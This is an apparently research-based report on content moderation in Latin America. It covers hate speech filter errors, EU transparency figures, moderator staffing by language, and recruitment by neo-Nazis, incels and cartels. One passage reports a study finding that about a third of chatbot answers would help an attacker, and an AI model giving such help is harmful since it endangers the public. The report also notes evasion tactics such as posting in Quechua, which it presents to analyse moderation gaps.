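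Swearing caused many of the errors. In the Portuguese sample, tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 19 times as common as hateful ones, the highest ratio of any language. A filter that caught every hateful tweet and wrongly flagged only one in ten of the offensive ones would still flag almost two offensive tweets for each hateful one. Offensive tweets did outnumber hateful ones among the Portuguese tweets that the best tool scored highest.

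Some neutral tweets also scored high because they quoted hate speech to criticise it. Others differed only slightly in wording from a hateful statement, or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the original message.

Regional usage adds to these difficulties. *Marica* is a homophobic insult in much of the Spanish-speaking world, but young Colombians of any sexual orientation use it among friends much as English speakers use "dude". *Sudaca* is a Spanish insult for South Americans that some South Americans have adopted with pride. A filter that has learned either word mainly as an insult will tend to flag friendly and proud uses too. *HateDay* cannot show how often this happens, because it treats Spanish as one language.

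#### Missed hate

Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets that the best tool missed, meaning those it ranked outside the top 1%. Hate aimed at people's politics was over-represented among these tweets in ten of the twelve language and country samples, and gender-based hate in seven. Political hate was common in both Spanish and Portuguese on the day of the sample, but academic datasets tend to neglect it in favour of subjects such as religion.

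This mismatch seems to matter more than the amount of data. Across the twelve samples, tools performed better where the targets in existing datasets more closely resembled the targets in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples did not correlate significantly with performance. Twelve samples are few, and a correlation does not prove a cause, but the result is a reason to doubt that labelling more Spanish and Portuguese posts would help unless those posts cover the people whom Latin American users attack.

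A Mexican annotator may also fail to recognise a slur specific to Chile or Argentina, and so label the tweet neutral or merely offensive. If the filter missed the slur too, the test would count the filter as correct. The Spanish results could therefore overstate the filter's accuracy for countries other than Mexico.

#### What human review would take

Because the tools make so many mistakes, Tonneau and colleagues advise against letting them remove posts automatically. They calculated how much hate people would catch by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets instead. Reviewing the top 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of it in most samples, while reviewing the top 10% would catch 70% to 90%. Based on each language's share of tweets, reviewing the top 10% would mean checking roughly 1.2 million Spanish and 1 million Portuguese tweets a day on one platform. User reports and better private filters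 would reduce the workload, but the estimate shows why companies are tempted to act on the score alone.

### Training data from the region

Latin American data exists for both languages. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes HateBR, a collection of comments from Brazilian politicians' Instagram accounts. Specialists graded how offensive each comment was and sorted the hateful ones into nine categories. For Spanish, the survey mentions 235,251 comments on 200 YouTube videos about discrimination against Venezuelan refugees in Peru and Ecuador, and a method for detecting misogyny in Latin American Spanish. A filter trained elsewhere could easily misjudge comments about politics, migration or gender.

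The labels used to train and test filters can also be unreliable. In the Portuguese collection that Röttger and colleagues describe, 18 non-specialists labelled the tweets, three per tweet, and their agreement was little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.17). A filter trained on those labels learns from contradictory examples, and even an excellent filter would score badly when tested against them. For *HateDay*, each team practised until its agreement reached 0.7 on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha).

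The best hint of how much local data can help comes from English, because Tonneau and colleagues also sampled four English-speaking countries. On Nigerian tweets, an open-source classifier built for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Part of this advantage may come from similar definitions, since the *HateDay* guidelines drew on those used to train the Nigerian classifier. Even so, a general English filter clearly did not suit every English-speaking country. Comparing countries such as Mexico, Colombia and Argentina in the same way would show whether a general Spanish filter has the same weakness.

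### What the platforms report in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, including Spanish and Portuguese. The figures cover only the service in the EU, so they exclude posts by people in Latin America.

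Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the automation overturn rate by language for January to June 2025. This is the share of posts and other content that Meta restored after its software had acted on them, out of all the content the software acted on. Meta (2025) published the same measure for Instagram.

| Platform | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
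| Facebook (EU) | 10.7% | 20.6% | 16.5% |
| Instagram (EU) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 8.1% |

On Facebook, Meta reversed automated decisions about twice as often in Spanish as in English, but on Instagram the rates were nearly the same. Italian shows the same pattern, with reversal rates of 23.1% on Facebook and 6.6% on Instagram. This suggests that the gap comes from something about Facebook and not the Spanish language, since software that was bad at Spanish would probably cause the problem on both platforms.

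The mix of content may explain a high overturn rate. Across all languages on Facebook in the EU, Meta restored 55 posts for every 100 complaints about nudity removals and 12 for every 100 about hateful conduct removals. A language in which the software removes many nude images would therefore tend to have a high overturn rate even if the filters handled its words well.

Meta calls the overturn rate only a rough indicator. It leaves out wrongful removals that users never appeal, and it includes posts that Meta sometimes restores for reasons other than an error. It also leaves out everything the filters missed, so large numbers of harmful posts in Spanish could stay up without affecting the rate.

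Newer reports, in a common format that applies from July 2025, do cover missed content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first of these reports from eight large platforms, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. By its own measure, its filters missed almost half of what they should have caught, and its accuracy was so high only because most posts are harmless. Instagram's recall was 0.73 and TikTok's was 0.94. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' videos and comments but 0.9996 for advertisements, a gap so large that it probably comes from different ways of calculating the number.

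Those figures are for all languages together. Facebook and Instagram also reported figures for each of the 24 official languages, while X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube divided their figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one passage that it reported by language and in another that it reported by country.) Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of its content, so it could not easily detect a language gap. In an earlier report, X used appeals and successful appeals by country as its measure of error.

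Outsiders cannot use the EU's public database of moderation decisions to fill these gaps. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million entries from eight platforms, found that the database lacks language-specific data.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. That is a share of everything people post, so it does not show what share of Meta's removals were wrong. In the example of 10,000 posts, the high threshold wrongly flagged only 0.5% of posts, but half of the flags were wrong. Meta also does not break the figure down by language, so it cannot show whether users in Brazil or Mexico lose more innocent posts than users in the United States.

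### Quechua and other Indigenous languages

About 10 million people speak Quechua, a group of related Indigenous languages in the Andes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, studied content moderation in Quechua, Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Tamil, and *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases. The Quechua research, done with help from the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, covered Central Quechua, Southern Quechua and Kichwa in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia. Across the project, the team interviewed users, moderators, activists and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

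Some users told Elswah and colleagues that they post in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua often goes unmoderated. The researchers place this among the tactics people use against moderation they consider unfair, along with changing letters, substituting emojis and avoiding certain words. Quechua speakers also worried about wrongful removals, and were more likely than Kiswahili or Maghrebi Arabic speakers to suspect companies of wanting to silence them.

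Both complaints can be true. A filter with almost no Quechua in its training data will miss most insults and threats in the language, but it can still react to a Spanish word in a mixed sentence, to an image, or to a Quechua word that resembles something prohibited. Writing in Quechua can therefore help a user avoid an unfair removal, but it can also help someone threaten a neighbour or advertise a fraud undetected. The study relies on people's accounts of their experience, so it cannot show what share of harmful Quechua posts stays up or whether anyone exploits the gap on a large scale.

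The small models that Ifebi and colleagues tested could barely separate harmful from harmless prompts in Guaraní, which suggests that better software alone will not solve the problem soon. Quechua has several varieties, and a filter trained on posts from Cusco might work poorly on Ecuadorian Kichwa. Any improvement will not appear in the European reports, because no Indigenous language of the Americas is an official EU language. Elswah and colleagues found that language technology researchers in the four regions have already collected and labelled data in their own dialects, often with help from students and friends, but that many feel the platforms make little use of their work.

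## How many people moderate content in Spanish and Portuguese?

Filters leave many unclear cases to human moderators, who usually need to understand the language of the post. X has a few dozen moderators who know Spanish and about half as many who know Portuguese. YouTube has hundreds for each. Relative to the amount people post, X gives both languages less than a tenth of the staff it gives English. YouTube's shortfall is much smaller, and the way Google counts its reviewers may explain part of it.

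These figures are public because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report both moderator numbers and error rates by language. X and YouTube use global moderation teams, so their European reports also give some idea of the staff available for posts from Mexico and Brazil.

### Moderators per post

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from reports covering summer 2023 to autumn 2024 and averaged them across reporting periods. If a company listed no moderators for an official EU language, they counted zero.

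A language with more posts needs more moderators, so the researchers also estimated how much content there is in each language on X and YouTube. For X, they used the 375 million tweets from one day in September 2022 from which *HateDay* drew its sample. For YouTube, they drew a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its confidence scores using labels from native speakers. For example, if only 70% of the texts that the software scores as 90% likely to be Portuguese are in Portuguese, the correction lowers that score to 70%.

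They could then compare each language with English:

relative allocation = (M ÷ V) ÷ (Mₑ ÷ Vₑ)

- M is the number of moderators for the language
- V is the volume of content in the language
- Mₑ and Vₑ are the same quantities for English

A result of 100% means the language has as many moderators per post as English. If a language had a quarter as much content as English and a tenth as many moderators, its relative allocation would be 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 40%.

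Relative to the number of daily posts, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Spanish, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English, which implies about two per million in Portuguese and in Spanish. On YouTube, languages spoken mainly in the global South received an average of 55% of the English allocation. The researchers included Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic in this group, but Google's reports list only EU languages, so the YouTube average presumably excludes Arabic.

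#### X's first report

Reports from late 2023 show that X's moderators were unevenly allocated across languages. All 2,294 were skilled in English and 41 knew Portuguese, according to DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). Daily Dot gives 20 for Spanish. The table combines these counts with each language's share of tweets, as calculated by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* from the same day in 2022. The last column applies the formula to this single report, so it differs slightly from the published averages.

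| Language | Share of tweets | Moderators | Relative allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6% | 2,294 | 100% |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 20 | about 4% |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 41 | about 9% |
| French | 1.6% | 52 | about 40% |
| German | 0.7% | 81 | about 140% |

There were almost ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, but X had four times as many moderators for German. Platforms could then be fined up to €50 million under Germany's Network Enforcement Act. The researchers suggest legal pressure as one explanation for such differences. They also mention advertising revenue, which gives companies a reason to protect wealthier markets, and differences in how much harmful content each language has. The data cannot separate these explanations, since Germany is both strictly regulated and rich.

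The English figure is probably too high, because it includes every moderator, even those who work mainly on German or Spanish posts. The tweets are also older than the staff counts. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large. If only half of X's moderators worked on English, the published figure for Spanish would rise only from 7% to 14%.

A later report from X, covering April to September and most likely from 2024, lists 1,275 moderators worldwide. Spanish is the main language of 15 of them and Portuguese of 5. A second list, of additional languages, has 41 people for Spanish and 22 for Portuguese. The two lists may overlap, so X had between 41 and 56 Spanish-speaking moderators and between 22 and 27 Portuguese-speaking ones. Using the 2022 tweet shares, the relative allocation is about 6% for Spanish and 2% for Portuguese if only main languages are counted, and about 21%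 and 12% at the highest count. Both languages remain far behind English either way.

### YouTube's counts

YouTube has a much larger team. The table shows the number of reviewers reported in the February 2025 edition of Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* and in the August edition.

| Language | 31 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,187 | 3,198 |
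| Spanish | 543 | 525 |
| Portuguese | 264 | 274 |
| German | 250 | 246 |
| Polish | 230 | 248 |
| No language needed | 5,747 | 6,908 |

In December 2024, there were 13.0% as many reviewers for Spanish as for English, and 6.3% as many for Portuguese. The three languages would have had equal staffing per video only if YouTube had 13 Spanish videos and about 6 Portuguese videos for every 100 in English. If it had 25 Spanish videos for every 100 in English (a hypothetical figure), Spanish would have had 52% as many reviewers per video as English (13.0 ÷ 25).

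Six months later, the ratios had risen to 16.4% for Spanish and 8.6% for Portuguese. With the same invented volume, the relative allocation for Spanish would rise to 66%. Both Spanish figures rose even though YouTube had 18 fewer Spanish reviewers, because the number of English reviewers fell by 989.

#### Is the 55% too low?

Reviewers who check images for nudity often do not need to know the language of a video. Until August 2024, YouTube counted these reviewers as English-language reviewers. *Language Disparities* mostly uses reports from before that change.

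In December 2024, adding the language-agnostic reviewers to the English ones would have more than doubled the English total, although some people may belong to both groups. If the older English counts were double what they should have been, and the researchers did not correct for this, the true average for Spanish and Portuguese would be about 110% instead of 55%, and YouTube would have had no shortfall relative to English.

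The English category includes engineers and managers who support moderation as well as people who review videos, which makes the other languages look worse staffed by comparison.

Comparisons that leave out English avoid both problems. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that YouTube gave most EU languages proportionally more moderators than English, but not Spanish or Portuguese. An inflated English count would lower the figures for all other languages equally, so it cannot explain why these two rank below most others. Polish had almost as many reviewers as Portuguese in June 2025, although Brazil has more than five times as many people as Poland. YouTube therefore seems to give Spanish and Portuguese fewer moderators relative to their content than most other European languages, though it is unclear how they compare with English.

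In *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, a separate study of the European reports, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez also found substantial differences in the ratio of moderators per language.

### What a headcount leaves out

YouTube's count of 525 Spanish reviewers includes everyone who reviewed at least ten Spanish videos in a six-month period and still worked there at the end of it. The number who review Spanish videos full-time could be much lower. Reviewers may also use translation tools, so some of the 525 may not be fluent in Spanish.

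YouTube counts people who work in several languages once for each language, so its language counts add up to more people than it employs. Meta's counts overlap even more. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English in its report for the second half of 2025, but only 4% worked exclusively in English. Dividing Meta's Spanish count by its English count would therefore compare the Spanish team with nearly the whole workforce.

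The companies also differ in whose posts their moderators handle. X told the EU that its teams "are not specifically designated to only work on EU matters", according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). Google likewise says the videos may come from anywhere and the reviewers may work anywhere. X's and Google's counts are therefore not limited to staff for Spain and Portugal, and the same few hundred or few dozen people may also have to cover Latin America. Meta also uses Spanish and Portuguese moderators for content from outside the EU, so its European figures may be a poor guide to the staff available for Brazil.

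None of the counts distinguishes between varieties of Spanish or Portuguese. Reviewers from Madrid and Monterrey are both counted as Spanish-language reviewers, but only the one from Monterrey is likely to know that a *caguama* is a large bottle of beer. Ten reviewers from the right country might be more useful than fifty from elsewhere for recognizing a threat written in local slang or a cartel's nickname.

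The counts also don't measure whether moderators make good decisions. Even trained native speakers often disagree. In the larger set of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled with the same three categories as *HateDay*, agreement was lowest in Spanish of the eight languages, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to Cohen's) of 0.36, followed by Portuguese at 0.38. Turkish was highest at 0.65. A moderator working alone may therefore be less consistent in Spanish than in most of the other languages, which is a reason to have several people review difficult cases.

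### Do more moderators remove more hate speech?

A company with few Spanish-language moderators could still enforce its rules as well in Spanish as in English, for example if its Spanish-speaking users posted less hate or its filters worked better in Spanish. To find out what Twitter removed, Tonneau and colleagues took 540,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company, and checked five months later which were still online.

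About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users and Twitter's moderators had removed 20.4%, and the researchers could not tell which of them had deleted a given tweet. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, accounted for 8.6%. After adjusting for differences between tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were not clearly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points, so Twitter could evidently remove some kinds of content much more often when it chose to.

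Removal of hateful tweets did not differ clearly between languages, which is evidence against the idea that a larger English team gave English speakers much better protection from hate. However, the comparison included only a few hundred hateful tweets, so it would have missed moderate differences. The staff counts are also from a year later, after the change of ownership, and the balance between languages may have been different in 2022.

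#### What the reported staff could achieve

The researchers then simulated a more effective system. Software ranks the tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get, and moderators work down the list. Each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators check each tweet. The researchers used the staff numbers that X reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of these staff work on hate speech, because hate speech accounted for that share of X's manual decisions in 2024.

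For Spanish, 31% of 20 moderators is about six people. Together they can make almost 5,000 checks a day, enough to check about 1,650 tweets three times each. People posted around 12 million Spanish tweets a day, so the team could review about one in 7,000. If hate was as common in Spanish as on average across the eight languages (0.29% of tweets), there would have been about 35,000 hateful tweets a day. Even if a filter sent the moderators only hateful tweets, more than nine in ten hateful tweets would go unreviewed.

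In the simulation, early removal of hateful tweets prevented an average of 24.5% of the likes, replies and other reactions to them across the six languages with reported staff. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic remained "effectively unmoderated".

This result probably underestimates what X could do. Its private filters may be better, and the team could review three times as many tweets if it assigned only one moderator to each. Some staff who speak Spanish as a second language could also help. But tripling 1,650 still gives only about 5,000 tweets a day, so moderating Spanish would need many more people or far better software.

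The cost would be considerable but not prohibitive. To prevent 80% of the exposure in all eight languages, X would have to spend an estimated 7.9% of its 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. The estimate assumes a wage of $20 an hour for English, adjusted for purchasing power elsewhere. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how platforms allocate resources, not technology. Their results support this for English and German, where the cost is far below the maximum fines British and German law allowed. They don't compare the cost with fines in Latin America.

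### How the companies explain their staffing

Google says that YouTube enforces its rules consistently around the world and argues that many decisions don't require knowing the language. The 6,908 language-agnostic reviewers are evidence for this. A reviewer can remove a Brazilian video that shows graphic violence without understanding Portuguese, but recognizing a spoken threat or a fake investment offer requires understanding the words.

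YouTube's main evidence that its system works is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. The company estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of views. The rate was about 8 to 9 in every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2024 and had risen to 14 to 15 by the second quarter of 2025. These rates are low, but they are worldwide averages, so they could stay low even if the rate in Portuguese were high. If reviewers do not recognise local slang, they will also miss the same harmful videos that the moderators missed.

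Google's *Transparency Report* breaks down YouTube's video removals by country of upload. In one reporting period, Brazil ranked second with 1,043,412 videos removed, behind India with 2,929,648. These removals show that YouTube moderates videos from Brazil, but not how many people reviewed them or how many harmful videos stayed up. A country that uploads a lot will have many removals even if enforcement is weak.

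X says it hired moderators who speak the languages most common in the reports it reviews. This is a sensible way to match staff to demand, but it can prolong a shortage. If Spanish-speaking users find that nobody acts on their reports, they may stop sending them, and X will see less need for Spanish-speaking moderators. X could address this concern by publishing the number of reports and the waiting time in each language.

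### Where the work is done, and how it is changing

Google's total includes vendors, temporary staff and independent contractors as well as employees, and X's moderators include people who work for vendors. Both companies' staffing tables list languages but not locations, so a Spanish reviewer could be in Bogotá, Barcelona or Manila. Readers therefore can't tell from the tables how much of the work the companies outsource to Latin America.

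The number of moderators is falling. X's total fell 44%, from 2,294 to 1,275, and about a third of the remaining staff had been in their role for less than a year. YouTube's global workforce fell from over 9,300 full-time equivalents to over 8,600 in the first half of 2025, but its Spanish and Portuguese teams changed little. Its count of English moderators fell sharply while its count of language-agnostic moderators rose by 1,161, which suggests that YouTube moved some people from the first category to the second. In the second half of the year, YouTube reported 6,024 language-agnostic moderators without explaining their role, according to Trujillo and colleagues.

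Some companies have openly linked cuts in moderation staff to automation. TikTok has put hundreds of moderation jobs in the United Kingdom at risk as it shifts towards AI, according to The Media Leader. Whether this harms users depends on what work the moderators did. Software can replace someone who removes copies of a known video, but the hate speech tools that Tonneau and colleagues tested make too many mistakes to work without human review.

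Meta announced its own change of direction in January 2025, under the title *More speech and fewer mistakes*. The Media Leader describes it as a significant reduction in moderation, inspired by X. With fewer automatic removals, Meta could take down fewer innocent posts by Latin American users, but it could also leave more abuse online. *Language Disparities* only has figures up to autumn 2024, so it cannot show which effect was larger. Comparing the two would require random samples of Spanish and Portuguese posts from the region before and after January 2025, with native speakers checking both what Meta removed and what it left up.

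## Which extremist and criminal groups recruit online in the region, and do they use AI?

A moderator needs some idea of who is likely to make a threat in order to recognise it in local slang. In Latin America, likely sources include neo-Nazis on Telegram, teenagers who admire school killers, and cartels that advertise jobs on TikTok. Police and researchers have documented how such groups use social media, but there is little public evidence that they use AI. The confirmed cases of extremists planning attacks with chatbots come from other regions. A July 2026 study found that about a third of chatbot answers would help an attacker, but it tested only English.

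| Group | What its members want | Language and main services in known cases | What a moderator or model needs to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo-Nazis and accelerationists | A racist state, or the collapse of the present one | Portuguese and English; Telegram, X, Instagram | Number codes, historical symbols, praise disguised as a joke, insults for people from Brazil's north-east |
| Admirers of school attacks | Notoriety, imitation | Portuguese; Twitter, Telegram | Names, photographs and dates of past attacks, often in a username or profile picture |
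| Networks that coerce minors | Power over victims, status in the group | Portuguese; Discord | Talk of games and challenges, euphemisms for self-harm, slang for closed groups |
| Misogynist communities | Revenge for rejection, company | Spanish; Facebook | English jargon in Spanish form, nicknames that rank men and women |
| Cartels and armed groups | Labour, money, territory | Spanish; TikTok, Facebook | Implausibly generous job offers, and emojis, hashtags or songs that stand for a group |

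Very few of these signs are harmful by themselves. Swastikas appear in history lessons, and many Mexicans with no connection to a cartel enjoy songs about traffickers. A filter that reacts to a single sign will remove many innocent posts. A reviewer from the region can look for combinations, such as a job offer with high pay, no named employer and an emoji that local people associate with a cartel.

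### Neo-Nazis and accelerationists

Accelerationists believe that terrorist attacks can hasten society's collapse and clear the way for a white state. Their best-known network, the Terrorgram Collective, operates mainly on Telegram, where it encourages attacks and publishes instructions for them, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's summary of the US government's notice (AILA, 2025). The U.S. Department of State's *Specially Designated Global Terrorist Designations of The Terrorgram Collective*, from January 2025, names the network and three men. The designation freezes any assets they have under US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to do business with them.

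One of the three, Ciro Daniel Amorim Ferreira, is Brazilian, and the others are from Croatia and South Africa. The ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, describes all three as foreign leaders of the collective. *Why the Terrorgram Collective Designation Matters* (Clarke, Carmichael and Hughes, 2025) treats the mix of nationalities as evidence of how international the network is. A designation is an administrative decision, not a conviction, and it does not show how many other Brazilians took part. Telegram said that years earlier it had removed several channels using the Terrorgram name, and that it bans similar content when it appears.

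Brazilian police have since acted against several other networks. On 4 August 2026, the civil police of the Federal District searched the homes of suspects who had allegedly discussed violence during that year's elections. There were eight suspects in five states (Macia, 2026, *Operação mira suspeitos de planejar ataque durante debates do segundo turno*). Police said the group shared manuals for making explosives and repeatedly mentioned Brasília as the destination for a mobilisation (Peduzzi, 2026, *PCDF investiga suspeitos de planejar atentados no período eleitoral*). Its members also talked about invading buildings and allegedly planned to blow one up during a presidential debate (Maia and Massei, 2026, *Grupo planejava explodir prédio durante debate presidencial*).

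People suspected of planning an attack in Brasília allegedly used Telegram communities to spread neo-Nazi, antisemitic and misogynist material (Schuch, 2026, *Polícia faz ofensiva contra grupos suspeitos de planejar ataque em Brasília*). A moderator who specialised in only one of these ideologies might miss how they combine.

Other members are older and socially connected. In June 2026, prosecutors in the southern state of Santa Catarina charged 14 people with belonging to a neo-Nazi organisation active in four states. Its members included police officers and a lawyer, according to TNOnline's *MP denuncia 14 integrantes de grupo neonazista* (2026).

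Two other investigations began with a public profile. Police in Santa Catarina arrested a man after someone used an official system to report an Instagram profile that glorified Nazism, according to *Operação em Santa Catarina prende homem por propagar ideologia nazista* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). A federal operation in September 2026 began with a technical analysis that identified an X profile repeatedly posting Nazi content, according to *PF e MPF fazem operação para reprimir apologia ao nazismo* (Freitas, 2026).

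The shortage of Portuguese-speaking moderators at X may not fully explain these profiles, because some were on Instagram, whose owner has far more staff. We can't tell whether either platform was slow to act without knowing how long each profile had been up and whether users had already reported it.

Nearly all the detailed recent cases are Brazilian, and the Spanish-speaking Southern Cone is less well documented. Brazil makes Nazi propaganda a specific crime, so its police have a reason to investigate an online profile before anyone plans an attack, and each investigation leaves a public record. The shortage of documented cases in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay therefore does not mean that those countries have fewer neo-Nazis in proportion to their populations.

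### School attacks and the case against Telegram

Some online communities treat school killers as celebrities. Members swap photographs, mark the anniversaries of attacks and sometimes encourage one another to imitate them. These communities overlap with neo-Nazi groups, but many members seem to care more about fame than about ideology.

In November 2022, a 16-year-old wearing a swastika killed four people at two schools in Aracruz, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Federal police found that he had belonged to antisemitic groups on Telegram and asked the company for data on the groups' members and administrators. Telegram provided only part of it. On 26 April 2023, a federal judge ordered Internet providers and app stores to block Telegram throughout Brazil and fined the company one million reais (about $200,000) for each day it failed to comply. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, replied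 that the data the court wanted was technologically impossible to obtain.

An appeals judge lifted the block on Telegram three days later but kept the fine. He considered it unreasonable to cut off a whole country's users, most of whom had nothing to do with the investigation. The dispute was about police access to data, not Telegram's failure to detect the groups, so more moderators would not have resolved it, though a better record of deleted groups might have.

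An earlier order had worked faster. In March 2022, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered Telegram blocked because it had ignored previous rulings, including one about a fugitive blogger's accounts. The company complied within two days, and he withdrew the order. Durov said Telegram had missed the court's emails. The threat of a block evidently prompted the company to act, though it also put millions of ordinary conversations at risk.

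In April 2023, days after a man killed four children at a nursery in Blumenau, officials from Brazil's Justice Ministry met with platforms and asked them to remove profiles that celebrated such killers. According to Brazilian press accounts, a Twitter representative argued that a killer's photograph in a profile did not by itself break the company's rules. The ministry then issued an order that threatened platforms with sanctions, and the minister, Flávio Dino, said that Twitter had become more cooperative.

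Twitter's argument has some merit, since newspapers publish the same photographs. But an account with a killer's face as its profile picture and the date of the attack in its username is hard to mistake for journalism. A moderator has to recognise the face and the date to see this, and a reviewer who knows only American attacks may not recognise a Brazilian one.

### Networks that coerce minors

Other networks target children. Members befriend a child on a game or chat service, obtain an intimate image or a secret, and threaten to expose it unless the child meets their demands, which can include self-harm on camera. The FBI has warned about international networks of this kind, and Brazilian police have investigated similar groups on Discord since at least 2023.

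In May 2025, police in Rio de Janeiro said they had prevented a bomb attack on a free Lady Gaga concert at Copacabana beach. According to the police, the suspects recruited teenagers online, spread hatred of LGBTQ people, and treated the attack as a collective challenge that would bring them notoriety. They also used the language of the singer's fans as cover. In groups like this, members usually seek control and status within the group, and any ideology may be superficial.

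These groups' vocabulary is hard to filter because many of the words also have ordinary uses. *Panela* means a cooking pot, but in Brazil it is also slang for a closed group of friends, and Brazilian reporters have used it for abusive groups on Discord. Words such as "challenge" and "mission" are common in ordinary gaming chats too. Behaviour is often the strongest signal, for example when an adult account contacts many children and quickly moves each one to a private chat.

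Many participants are also minors, and a child who recruits another may be acting under threat. If a platform only bans the account, it can destroy evidence and leave the victim with the same blackmailer on another service. Discord forbids this conduct and reports child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases, which can pass reports to police abroad. These reports depend on somebody noticing the abuse, but much of it happens in private groups or live calls, where filters have no public posts to check.

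### Misogynist communities in Mexico

Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Most members of incel communities never attack anyone, and some join for company. The danger comes from a few groups that praise killers and present violence as revenge.

In September 2025, a 19-year-old student stabbed a 16-year-old to death at CCH Sur, a public school in Mexico City, and wounded a worker. Mexican newspapers reported that he had posted in incel groups on Facebook before the attack. The 16-year-old was male, so a filter that looked only for threats against women might have missed the risk. It is unclear how much the groups influenced him, because a troubled person may look for such a community after deciding to commit violence.

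Mexican incels take much of their vocabulary from English-language forums, translating some terms and respelling others. A model trained on English may therefore recognize the ideas but miss the Mexican insults mixed in with them. *HateDay* found that gender-based hate was often over-represented among the tweets that filters missed, which is a reason for concern. It is not clear whether anyone had reported the student's posts to Facebook before the attack, so the case is weak evidence about whether moderation works.

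### Cartels and armed groups

Cartels mostly recruit for labour, seeking lookouts, drivers, gunmen and drug production workers, and they advertise where young people spend their time. *Criminal recruitment on TikTok* (2025), a study by El Colegio de México's Seminar on Violence and Peace with Northeastern University's Civic A.I. Lab, documents over a hundred active accounts connected with recruitment, criminal propaganda, weapons sales or human trafficking.

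Animal Político's *Mexico* (2025) reports that the accounts combined job promises with particular emojis, hashtags and music, and that some were connected to Central America. Primicias' *Cartel Jalisco Nueva Generación y de Sinaloa, de México, usan TikTok* (2025) reports that the offers listed good pay, holidays, clothing and tactical equipment, and that 54% of the accounts were linked to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, known as the *cuatro letras*.

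These findings are preliminary, and the researchers searched for the accounts rather than taking a random sample. The 54% is a share of the accounts they found and may partly reflect how openly the Jalisco cartel uses its symbols. An account with those symbols could also belong to a fan, or to a swindler trying to collect a registration fee from applicants. Still, the study shows that TikTok hosted a substantial number of such accounts when the subject was already national news.

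A month before the study came out, Mexico's federal authorities described the cartels' digital recruitment methods and deactivated 39 accounts, according to a follow-up report from El Colegio de México. The researchers still had a hundred accounts to analyse in April. Removing accounts one at a time seems a poor way to stop recruitment, since a recruiter can open a new one in minutes and keep the same emojis. Moderators who know the current codes could search for those instead, though recruiters would probably change them in response.

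The authorities made their announcement in the same month that a group of families searching for missing relatives reported finding human remains and hundreds of personal belongings at Rancho Izaguirre, a ranch in Jalisco. A year later, in March 2026, the families called on TikTok and Meta to meet them to discuss recruitment through the companies' services. The seminar supported them in El Colegio de México's *A un año del hallazgo del Rancho Izaguirre* (2026), which repeats their complaint about weak checks on profiles and job advertisements.

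Many recruits do not know whom they will be working for. Cartels lure some with offers of ordinary jobs, then hold them by force. *Criminology and social communication in the prevention of forced recruitment* describes the forced recruitment of minors as a systematic practice, most common where poverty, inequality and weak institutions coincide. It examines the state of Guanajuato, where rival cartels are fighting for control and young people risk being murdered or captured. Aguayo and Arroyo Beristain (2025), in *TikTok*, add that cartels use the platform to lure girls into prostitution. An automatic ban for "contact with a cartel" would therefore punish potential victims who reply to these advertisements.

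Some people who praise a cartel online do not work for one. When the Jalisco cartel's leader, El Mencho, was killed in an operation involving US intelligence, researchers at El Colegio de México documented posts expressing sympathy, support or justification for him or the cartel within hours of the announcement. Some may have come from members and others from people who dislike the government or enjoy provoking strangers. A platform might reasonably remove a job offer from the cartel but leave up a tasteless tribute to its leader.

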